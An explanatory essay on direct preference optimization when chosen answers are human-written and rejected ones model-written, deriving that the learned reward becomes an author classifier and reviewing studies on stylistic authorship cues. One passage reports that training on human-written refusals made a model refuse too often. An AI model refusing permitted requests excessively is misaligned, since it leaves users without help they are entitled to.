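# What preference optimization learns when the chosen answer is human-written and the rejected one is the model's own

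## Preference pairs, DPO and the problem of who wrote the answer

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Developers use it late in a model's training, for matters where no single answer is correct, such as tone, helpfulness, when to refuse and how to tell a story. Normally, people or other models compare the two answers and pick one. The makers of some datasets skip this comparison. They mark one answer as better because a person or a stronger model wrote it, and the other as worse because it came from the model in training or a weaker one. It is not obvious what a model learns from such data.

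### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the answer so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36. The probability that model π gives to answer y after prompt x is usually written π(y | x).

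Such products shrink quickly. An answer of 300 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of that answer is about −208, and a figure closer to zero means a more probable answer. A model can score any text this way, whoever wrote it. For a page from a novel, the sum of the log-probabilities of the novelist's words measures how likely the model was to write that page itself. Perplexity expresses the same thing per token, and high perplexity means the model would rarely produce the text.

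Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses this score directly. The developer supplies prompts with good answers, and training raises the log-probability of those answers without comparing them to bad ones. This suits arithmetic better than fiction, because in open-ended writing one reference answer is rarely the only good one. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason for adding comparisons.

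### The DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected one. The older way to use such pairs is to first train a reward model to score chosen answers above rejected ones, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the pairs, in what the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a "supervised learning-like fashion".

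The derivation begins with the goal of the older method: find the model whose answers earn the highest reward r(x, y), minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as SFT left it. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

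r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The other ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons. In it, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is σ(difference of their rewards), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

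loss = −log σ(margin)

margin = β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)]

The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. An answer's implicit reward is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The loss falls as the margin grows.

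Suppose the prompt asks for a description of a harbour at dawn. The chosen answer is 200 tokens from a novel, the rejected answer is 200 tokens from the model, and β is 0.1, a common setting. The figures below are invented, but their proportions are plausible.

| | Novelist's passage (chosen) | Model's passage (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −600 | −200 |
| Log-probability after some training | −590 | −220 |
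| Change | +10 | −20 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | +1.0 | −2.0 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After training, the margin is 1.0 − (−2.0) = 3.0, σ(3.0) is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, close to its minimum of 0. Yet the model still gives its own passage a much higher log-probability than the novelist's, −220 against −590, because the loss depends only on how much each has changed from the reference model. The loss can also fall this far without the novelist's passage becoming more probable. If its log-probability had dropped to −610 while that of the model's own passage dropped to −240, the margin would again be 3.0 and the loss the same.

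Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−margin). In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has little further effect on training. In their experiments, a naive version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

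The loss contains no term for quality and none for authorship. It sees two probabilities under each of two models, and a label.

### On-policy and off-policy text

Text is on-policy if it comes from the model in training or a recent copy of it, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as a person or a different model. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model writes two answers to each prompt and people say which they prefer, so both answers are on-policy when training starts. Because the same model wrote both, authorship cannot explain why one was labeled as preferred.

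The DPO paper expected that developers would rather reuse public datasets than collect new ones. When the model that wrote the data is unavailable, the paper recommends first running SFT on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

The two answers in a pair can differ much more in log-probability when different models wrote them. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) measured this difference with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the reference model. It averaged about 32 when Llama-2-7B-Chat had written both answers, and about 226 when Google's Gemma-2-9B had written one and Mistral-7B the other. The contrast was weaker for a smaller reference model, Llama-3.2-1B, at 120 and 228 respectively.

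### Labels that cost nothing

Asking people to compare answers is slow and expensive, but a great deal of human-written text already exists. A developer can create a preference pair without anyone reading the answers by taking an existing human answer, sampling a second one from a model, and assuming that the human answer is better.

This saving introduces an authorship confound. If the chosen answer is human-written and the rejected one is the model's own in every pair, any feature that marks human prose also marks the chosen answer. That includes punctuation habits as well as richer plots, if human plots are richer. A larger dataset labelled the same way does not weaken the confound. Huang and Goyal classify preference datasets by where the answers come from and how they are labelled, and they treat fixed labelling by source as a separate class. That class includes SPIN, which labels a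 dataset's reference answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected.

The clearest examples come from fiction, because Project Gutenberg offers thousands of novels free of copyright. Jon Durbin's Gutenberg DPO set, built on passages from novels, was used to train *flammen15-gutenberg-DPO-v1-7B*, a small model for role-play and creative writing. A newer collection, Alembic-DPO, has an English Gutenberg portion in which the chosen answers are public-domain prose and the rejected ones are synthetic. In *Inkling-Gutenberg-DPO-LoRA*, a developer who publishes as nbeerbower describes training Thinking Machines' Inkling, a very large open model, on 3,719 of these pairs. The dataset included verdicts from a model acting as judge, but nbeerbower didn't use them, because a judge working from reconstructed prompts can reward obedience to the prompt over fidelity to the literary source. Pairs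 were selected by an automatic quality score, and the chosen answer in each was determined solely by who wrote it.

Over 116 training steps, the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly rose from about half to all, and the margin reached 21. With β at 0.1, the formula above implies that the log-probabilities of the two answers had moved apart by about 210. nbeerbower expected training to go this quickly, given a capable model and a "high-contrast dataset". But the answers could differ in literary merit or only in surface features, and either difference could produce a perfect score. The distinction matters less than usual for this adapter, because its stated purpose is partly to steer Inkling away from formulaic AI phrasing.

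In the best-known case, Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, models wrote both answers. The dataset holds 12,859 pairs, and according to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and Llama-13B the rejected ones. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, by Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, also lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as a source of chosen answers and objects that the dataset assumes those answers are always best. Argilla had a version of GPT-4 rate both answers in every pair, in shuffled order. It rated the rejected answer higher in about 2,000 pairs and scored about 4,000 as ties, so it agreed with the original label in only a little over half the dataset. Any bias the judge had towards GPT-4's prose would have favoured the original labels.

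Intel used the pairs to align *Neural-Chat-v3-1*, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral-7B. That model had written neither answer in a pair, so all the text was off-policy. *Punish the Pun-ish* (2025) pairs existing puns with puns from the fine-tuned model itself, which is close to the pure case of a human answer against the model's own. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) reverses this arrangement for fiction. The model in training, Llama 3-8B, supplied every chosen answer and the older Llama 2-7B supplied every rejected one, so the preferred text was on-policy. Source labelling and off-policy training often go together, but they are separate choices.

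Whether the human answer is better depends on the human and the model. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found that readers preferred prose from models trained on authors' books to prose by expert writers. Always marking the human text as chosen would have mislabelled many of those comparisons.

Even where the assumption holds, the pairs can train a model badly. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained reward models for stories on pairs of human and machine-written stories. Training converged quickly, but the reward models were poor. The researchers blame the "substantial quality gap and surface differences" between the two kinds of story, but don't separate the two causes. They were training a model to score stories, whereas DPO trains the model that generates the text, but the pairs have the same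 flaw in both cases.

### Three readings

A model trained to prefer human-written answers over its own may learn to recognize quality, or it may learn cues to who wrote the answer. Problems may also come from training on text the model would rarely produce. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same dataset.

On the quality reading, the label is easy to obtain and mostly accurate about which answer is better. Authorship does track quality in many settings. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that stories by language models are three to ten times less likely to pass expert evaluation than stories by professional authors. With a gap that wide, a rule that always prefers the professional will seldom be wrong, and a model may learn more from thousands of roughly correct labels than from a few hundred careful ones. Fast convergence would then mean only that the difference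 in quality is easy to detect.

According to the source-cue reading, the model learns to recognize who wrote each answer. A stock phrase or formatting habit can recur across many pairs and takes little training to learn, whereas a coherent plot looks different in every story. The preference objective can certainly teach a model to recognize authorship. *HLPD* (2025) describes doing this deliberately to detect machine-revised text. It trains on human texts paired with machine revisions that keep the content identical, and the human version is always preferred. Because the content is the same, the model learns style, as intended. In a dataset meant to teach storytelling or safety, learning style in this way would lower the loss without teaching the intended task.

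According to the improbable-text reading, the problem is that the chosen answer is too unlike anything the model would write. Raising the probability of very unlikely text may take large changes to the model, and those changes can affect its behaviour on other prompts. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a similar problem in teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests. Human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, and training on them made the model refuse too often and forget earlier skills. Training on refusals that the model itself had written, under a system prompt that induced it to refuse, avoided those side effects. However, changing the author both made the chosen answers more probable and removed the human style that distinguished them from the rejected ones, so the result also fits the source-cue reading.

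## What the DPO loss learns when the author decides the label

A short derivation gives the exact model that minimizes the DPO loss on source-labelled pairs. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, DPO learns every difference between human and model text in proportion to how well that difference identifies the author. Real training falls short of this ideal, mostly in ways that favour source cues over quality.

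### The best implicit reward is an author classifier

Suppose people respond to prompt x by writing y with probability p_H(y | x), and the model that supplies the rejected answers writes y with probability p_M(y | x). Each pair contains a human answer, marked chosen, and an independent model answer, marked rejected.

Take any two possible answers, a and b. For a to be chosen and b rejected, a person must have written a and the model b, which happens with a frequency proportional to p_H(a) × p_M(b). The reverse order has a frequency proportional to p_H(b) × p_M(a). Whenever these two answers meet in a pair, the odds that a is the chosen one are therefore

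odds = [p_H(a) / p_M(a)] ÷ [p_H(b) / p_M(b)]

The average DPO loss over such pairs is lowest when σ(margin) equals the share of them in which a is chosen. That happens when the margin equals the logarithm of the odds:

margin = log [p_H(a) / p_M(a)] − log [p_H(b) / p_M(b)]

One reward function meets this condition for all pairs of answers at once:

implicit reward of y = log [p_H(y | x) / p_M(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

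The constant cancels in the margin, so the loss does not determine it. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae et al., 2025) treats DPO in general as estimating a ratio of probabilities by logistic regression. When the labels record who wrote each answer, the ratio compares how likely the human and the model are to write a given answer.

This log-ratio is also the best possible author classifier. Given a human answer and a model answer to the same prompt, no rule picks out the human one more often than choosing the answer with the higher ratio. For single answers, *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a pool with equal numbers of real and synthetic answers, the probability that an answer is real is σ of its log-ratio. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024),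 which introduced SPIN, describes the function SPIN learns as a "degree of belief" that a text came from the reference data and not from the model.

The derivation doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The Bradley–Terry model is normally a debatable assumption about how raters choose, but it fits source-labelled pairs exactly, with evidence of human authorship in place of reward. Even if readers care a great deal about factual accuracy, it adds nothing to the reward if 80% of human answers and 80% of model answers are accurate and accuracy is unrelated to other features.

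### From the reward to the trained model

The implicit reward is β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Setting this equal to the best reward and solving for π gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [p_H(y | x) / p_M(y | x)]^(1/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove this for any dataset whose chosen and rejected answers are independent draws. They also show that reinforcement learning would produce the same model if the reward were log(p_H/p_M). In other words, DPO on source-labelled pairs aims at the model that a developer would get by rewarding text for convincing a perfect detector of human writing.

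If the rejected answers come from the reference model itself, then p_M = π_ref, and at β = 1 the reference model cancels out, leaving π = p_H. The trained model would write exactly as people do, with their strengths and flaws in the original proportions. With a smaller β, it overshoots the human distribution. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so an answer that people are twice as likely to write as the reference model becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times more probable before rescaling, when doubling would have matched the human frequency. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, which means exponents of 10 to 33. In practice, developers stop after one or a few passes over the data, before the model reaches this optimum, so the formula shows the direction in which training moves the model.

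Theorem 5.4 in the SPIN paper is the same result, with λ in place of β:

new model ∝ old model × (p_data / old model)^(1/λ)

SPIN repeats the procedure, and each round's model writes the rejected answers for the next. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss gives no reason to change a model that already matches the data, and note that a larger λ makes training more stable as the model gets close. According to the formula, each exact update multiplies the gap in log-probability between model and data by 1 − 1/λ, apart from rescaling. At λ = 1 the gap closes in one round. At λ = 0.5 it keeps its size and changes sign, and below 0.5 it grows from round to round.

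### A worked example with two features

Suppose answers differ in only two features, one of style and one of quality, which occur independently. The style feature, such as a punctuation habit, appears in 90% of human answers and 10% of the model's. The quality feature, such as an ending that follows from the plot, appears in 60% of human answers and 50% of the model's.

An answer scores log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 with the style feature and log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 without it, a difference of 4.39. For quality, the corresponding scores are log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22, a difference of 0.41. The difference for style is almost eleven times as large because the style feature is much better evidence of who wrote the answer.

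The trained model's feature frequencies follow from their odds, which training multiplies by exp(reward difference / β). At β = 0.5, the odds of the style feature grow by a factor of 81² = 6,561, from 1:9 to 729:1, and the odds of the quality feature grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 1:1 to 2.25:1.

| | Style feature | Quality feature |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 10% | 50% |
| Human answers | 90% | 60% |
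| Exact optimum, β = 2 | 50% | 55% |
| Exact optimum, β = 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Exact optimum, β = 0.5 | 99.9% | 69% |
| Exact optimum, β = 0.1 | over 99.99% | 98% |

The exact optimum improves both features, so an authorship confound does not by itself stop a model from learning quality. At β = 0.5, the model writes good endings more often than the people it learned from. Pan and colleagues' formula allows a model to end up much better than its chosen answers when β is below 1, but only in good qualities that are more common in the chosen text than in the rejected text. They still think it unreasonable to expect that much improvement.

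Their experiments show how much the quality of the chosen answer matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from several sources, which a reward model had sorted into five levels of quality. On the UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst answers always rejected, improving the chosen answers from low to best quality raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general conversation, from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best answers always chosen, replacing the worst rejected answers with good ones lowered the score by only about three points, to 33.6. Quality, not authorship, determined the labels in these pairs, so the experiments don't test what happens when the two would give different labels.

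Overshooting is harmful wherever human text is worse than the model's. If the quality figures are swapped, so that 50% of human answers and 60% of the model's have good endings, only 40% of the trained model's answers have good endings at β = 0.5, and under 3% do at β = 0.1. Overshooting also amplifies small flaws in human text that is better overall. If 5% of human answers and 1% of model answers contain a spelling mistake, about one in five of the trained model's answers would contain one at β = 0.5.

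The example also shows the effect of the sign change in SPIN's update. After one exact round at λ = 0.5, the style feature is more common in the model's answers than in human ones. It now indicates that the model wrote the answer, so the next round penalizes it. That round would return both features to their starting frequencies of 10% and 50%.

Overshooting depends on the rejected answers staying fixed while the model changes. Pan and colleagues also analyse a version in which the current model writes new rejected answers throughout training. When β is small, all pairs have a weight of about one half, and the pushes on the model's own fresh samples average out to zero. Training is then close to SFT on the chosen answers, with a weak pull towards the reference model. In their tests on AlpacaEval 2, this version of DPO scored 19.0 with one set of prompts and 37.6 with another, compared with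 18.7 and 35.8 for plain SFT on the same chosen answers.

The density-ratio formula leads to the same conclusion. With the trained model itself in the place of p_M, the solution becomes

π ∝ p_H^(1/(1+β)) × π_ref^(β/(1+β))

which is a compromise between the human distribution and the reference model. In the example, at β = 0.1, it has the style feature in 86% of answers and the quality feature in 59%, slightly short of the human figures.

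### How a style cue slows the learning of quality

If style and quality are equally easy for the model to express, the model in the example starts out learning style eight times as fast as quality. The exact optimum doesn't show the order in which a model learns. In 81% of pairs, the chosen answer has the style feature and the rejected one lacks it. The reverse holds in 1%, and the answers match on style in the other 18%. For quality, the figures are 30%, 20% and 50%. Before training, every pair has a weight of one half, so the net push towards style is 0.5 × (0.81 − 0.01) = 0.40 and the net push towards quality is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.05.

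Once the style feature alone produces a margin of 4.39, the gradient weight σ(−margin) on a pair that style orders correctly is 1/82, or about 1.2%. Most of the dataset then has almost no effect on the model, regardless of what else the model could have learned from those pairs. The total push towards quality drops to about a fifth of its initial size, and over 80% of what remains comes from the 18% of pairs whose answers match in style.

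Once the model has learned style, learning quality as well barely lowers the loss. Style alone brings the average loss from 0.693 down to 0.179, and adding quality brings it to 0.177. A developer who watched only the training loss could not tell whether the model had learned both features or just a punctuation habit.

Real text has many source cues, and their rewards add up. Five independent features like the one in the example would give an average margin of 17.6. In the Inkling run on Gutenberg pairs, the margin reached 21, where a pair's weight is less than one in a billion. If some combination of cues separates the two authors perfectly, the loss has no finite optimum, so the margin can grow indefinitely while the weight on all pairs shrinks towards zero.

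β affects how far the model moves before this happens. A margin of 4.39 requires the log-probabilities of the two answers to move apart by about 9 at β = 0.5 and by about 44 at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore allows much larger changes to the model before a pair loses its influence. It doesn't make quality any easier to learn relative to style.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated this effect before DPO existed, using a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. In one arrangement of the points, the network needed both the horizontal and the vertical position, and it learned both. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network learned only the horizontal position, which was enough to reach a negligible loss. The network was trained with cross-entropy, which for two classes has the same logistic form as the DPO loss.

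Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, found a related pattern when they used DPO to train the last layer of Llama-2-7B. The model learned to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would say a given statement, with 500 statements that fitted a persona and 500 that did not. The loss fell faster for personas whose two groups of statements were further apart in the model's internal representation. When they trained two behaviours at once, the one their theory gave higher priority improved faster, and the gap was larger when the priorities differed more.

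Their measure of priority compares each behaviour's direction in the representation with the average direction across all behaviours. A behaviour has higher priority the easier it is to distinguish and the more its direction aligns with the others. Source cues in a source-labelled dataset should score high on both, since they all point to the same label. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment used single-word answers and statements that each belonged to one behaviour, whereas style and quality occur together in the same novel or essay.

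Limited data adds to the advantage of style. The derivation assumed that every possible pair of answers appears often enough to estimate its odds, but a real dataset usually has one human answer and one model answer per prompt, so the model can learn only from features that recur across prompts. It takes around ten pairs to establish that a feature appears in 90% of one author's answers and 10% of the other's, but a few hundred to establish a difference between 60% and 50%, even if the feature is as easy to recognize as a punctuation mark. A well-made ending is harder to recognize, so it would take more pairs.

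The model's flexibility is limited too. Kim, Bae and colleagues note that training often misses the optimum because of limited capacity and imperfect optimization. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that limited capacity lets a real model express only a subset of all possible reward functions as implicit rewards, because the model cannot set the probability of each answer separately. A model that cannot fit the whole log-ratio gets the lowest loss by fitting the parts that reduce it most. In the example, the model would give up quality first, which raises the loss by 0.002.

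### Why both answers can become less probable

With pairs of every kind, DPO can also increase the margin while making both answers less probable, as in the harbour example. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general version: if a model minimizes the loss, scaling down its probabilities for all the answers in the dataset and giving the freed probability to any other answers produces another model that minimizes it. This can't happen in the idealized derivation, where p_H and p_M cover all possible answers and there are no others to receive the freed probability, but a real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible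 answers.

Wang and colleagues designed SPACE partly to remove this freedom. Its loss scores human and model answers separately, so the level of each reward matters as well as the gap. They argue that a loss based only on the gap becomes uninformative as the model's answers approach the human ones. That is true if the two texts in each pair are identical, but if they only come from the same distribution, the average DPO loss is still lowest when all answers to a prompt have the same reward.

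In practice, both probabilities often do fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency of DPO to push both towards zero and cites eleven papers on it. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer an explanation. The name stands for a drastic drop in the probability of rejected answers, a degradation of training into mere suppression of those answers, and a dispersion of probability to answers that appear in no pair. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that

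(gradient for rejected) / (gradient for chosen) = −π(chosen | x) / π(rejected | x)

As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the chosen answer's gradient vanishes. Because the two answers share words and patterns, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's, and the lost probability goes to other answers.

The gradient ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula for the margin implies that the gradients with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities are always equal in size and opposite in direction. Yan and colleagues themselves find in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale for both answers. Much of the explanation therefore has to come from what the two answers have in common.

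*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows mathematically that DPO can lower the chosen answer's probability when the two answers are similar. When Kim, Bai and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen answer and another answer similar in meaning became more probable, and the rejected answer became less probable. After a step on a batch of pairs, many chosen answers had become less probable, because updates meant for one answer also changed the probabilities of related ones.

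Yan and colleagues first reproduced the effect in a small system with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers, 2 of which never appeared in a pair. The probability of the chosen answers rose at first and later fell, while the 2 unseen answers gained probability. They then trained two Baichuan2 language models on mathematics problems, using four combinations of who wrote the chosen and rejected answers. The dataset's worked solutions represented outside text, and Baichuan2-33B and the weaker Qwen-7B supplied the model-written answers. The table gives the 33B model's average log-probability per token before and after training.

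| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Chosen, before → after | Rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 |
| Dataset solutions | Own | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 |
| Own | Qwen-7B | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen-7B | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 |

The chosen answers became less probable only where the same model had written both answers, and the 13B model showed the same pattern. This fits the explanation from shared wording, since two answers by one author tend to have more in common. In the second row, which is the closest in this experiment to pairing human answers with the model's own, the chosen text became more probable and the rejected text less, as a developer would want.

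The models trained to prefer dataset solutions were no better than those trained only on their own answers. GPT-4 graded their answers on held-out problems and on SuperCLUE-Math, a separate test not used in training. Before training, the 33B model gave fully correct answers to 25.7% of the held-out problems and 79.5% of SuperCLUE-Math. Training on pairs in which both answers were the model's own raised these figures to 29.9% and 80.2%. Training it to prefer dataset solutions to its own answers raised the held-out figure almost as much, to 29.2%, but lowered the SuperCLUE-Math figure to 72.2%. This is what one would expect if the model had learned the style of one dataset's solutions along with some of their mathematics.

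The 13B model's results complicate that account. With dataset solutions as the chosen answers, it got worse on the held-out problems, from 6.0% to 4.8%, and slightly better on SuperCLUE-Math, from 46.3% to 47.9%. Its rejected answers came from the 33B model, whose output the researchers treated as equivalent to the 13B model's own. The comparison also changes both who wrote the chosen answer and how it was chosen. In the pairs with two Baichuan answers, GPT-4 had picked the best and worst of eight attempts, so those labels reflected a judgement of quality, while the dataset solutions were chosen by default.

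## How reliably text reveals its author, and whether training uses the cue

The best implicit reward on source-labelled pairs is an author classifier, so how much a model can learn about authorship depends on how many source cues the answers contain. Recent studies find a great many of these cues. There is less evidence on whether models learn to use them during preference training, and the findings are less consistent.

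### Human text against model text

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) ran a test that resembles how a Gutenberg pair is built. They gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from fiction and news to podcast transcripts, and asked them to write the next 500 words in the same style. They then compared the results with what the person had written next.

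Their classifier used only 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric, such as average word length and the rate of hedging phrases. It usually distinguished human text from any single model's text with 93–98% accuracy, even when the training and test texts came from different collections. When it had to identify whether a text came from a person or from one of six models, its accuracy was 66%, against 14% for guessing. Most errors in that test confused two sizes of the same model, and the classifier mistook only 4.2% of the model texts for human ones.

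Some of the differences were large. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on the rail, she waited") 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Training can reduce its loss by using differences like these, even though nobody would choose between two continuations by counting participles.

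Two of the six models were base models, which have learned only to continue text. They wrote much more like people, and a simpler classifier separated them from human writers only about 75% of the time. Most of the difference seems to come from instruction tuning, which later teaches a model to follow requests. Developers usually sample rejected answers from a tuned model, so their pairs will tend to contain the stronger cues.

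Other comparisons had similar results. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models contained 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays by people, and half as many pronouns. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a wider range of words and phrases than language models do and vary their phrasing more.

Scientific prose is harder to classify. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a model based on linguistic features reached an AUC of only 0.65. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random text of one kind a higher score than a random text of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers also did much worse on scientific abstracts, though the machine-written ones came from GPT-3.5, which the classifiers had never seen. Scientific writing is formal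 and full of nouns whether a person or a model writes it, so there may be fewer differences for a classifier to detect.

People who often use language models for writing can recognize model-written text as well as the best detection software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, collected 150 magazine and newspaper articles and had models write 150 counterparts with the same titles and similar lengths. On the first 60 articles, four people who didn't use language models for writing were close to chance, labeling 57% of the model-written articles and just over half of the human ones as model-written. Five people who often used the models for writing caught 93% of the model-written articles and mislabeled under 5% of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of those five was wrong once.

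The five readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of the explanations they gave for their decisions, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and punctuation in 25%. They also mentioned originality in 24% and clarity in 20%, which are aspects of quality. These readers treated weak writing as one sign that a model had written the text, so a loss that rewards human authorship would also reward some quality. Other cues were unrelated to quality. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and only one of the five readers noticed such names.

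Longer texts give more evidence of who wrote them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) showed two PhD students three-sentence passages from research papers. Neither could tell papers by GPT models from human papers of 2019 better than chance. But the cues accumulate over a whole paper. GPT-6-sol used the phrase "rather than" in all 200 papers it wrote from 2019 titles and abstracts, at about 18 times the rate in the human originals. Answers in preference datasets are often several paragraphs long, so such habits can appear in them too.

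### Telling models apart, and what survives paraphrase

In many datasets, the chosen answer comes from a stronger model instead of a human, so it also matters whether a classifier can tell models apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers. With only two models to choose from, accuracy was always at least 97%. This kind of accuracy measures how separable a set of answers is, and researchers have applied the same idea to safety pairs.

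To find where the cues were, Sun and colleagues altered the answers and retrained the classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy among five chat models (chance: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only (headings, lists, bold and so on) | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
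| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice alone was nearly enough to identify the model. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", and Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Yet paraphrase and translation, which replace the wording, lowered accuracy by only about six points. The remaining cues must lie largely in the content, such as how much detail an answer gives and what it covers. Even summaries kept enough of these cues for the classifier to be almost three times as accurate as guessing.

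Stripping out lists and bold type before training also removes only a small part of the cue. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller open models to answer in plain text, accuracy in identifying the author fell from 96.3% to 91.4%.

Russell and colleagues' readers did equally well on a batch in which a model had paraphrased the machine-written articles. Their majority vote was right on all 60 articles. They mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for the paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for unparaphrased ones, so a model that rewrites a text can evidently add its own habits. These habits persist even when a model is asked to imitate somebody. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, and the reviews still formed a separate cluster for each model.

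The cues nearly disappear when both answers come from one model at the same stage of training. Sun and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 3.1-8B with different sampling methods, and the classifier told any two methods apart less than 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Same-source pairs are like this before a judge ranks the answers. But the classifier separated the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy, so an old checkpoint can be as recognizable as a different author.

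### Whether reward models favour one kind of author

Telling human text from AI text is a different skill from judging writing quality. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) tested Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, as a judge of writing quality. Its choices were nearly random on pairs other than human versus AI text. A model that had learned only to recognize human prose would likewise struggle to rank two human stories, or two of its own.

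Reward models are supposed to judge quality, but they may also respond to authorship. The cleanest test would score human and model text that readers consider equally good. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) came close, using 100 human stories and 100 by five models. Neither the human raters nor the model acting as judge was told who wrote each story. People rated the two groups about equally on nine of eleven qualities, including originality and overall creativity, and rated the AI stories slightly higher on the other two. The model judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven. For creativity, it gave every AI story the maximum of 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90.

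That judge was a general language model with a scoring prompt, not a trained reward model. Other results for such judges conflict. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers scored model-written research papers 0.14 to 0.33 points above matched human papers. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI models judging literary style showed a preference only when the texts were labeled. They chose the AI text 49.7% of the time without labels, 39.6% when a label correctly called it AI-authored, and 62.7% when a label called it human.

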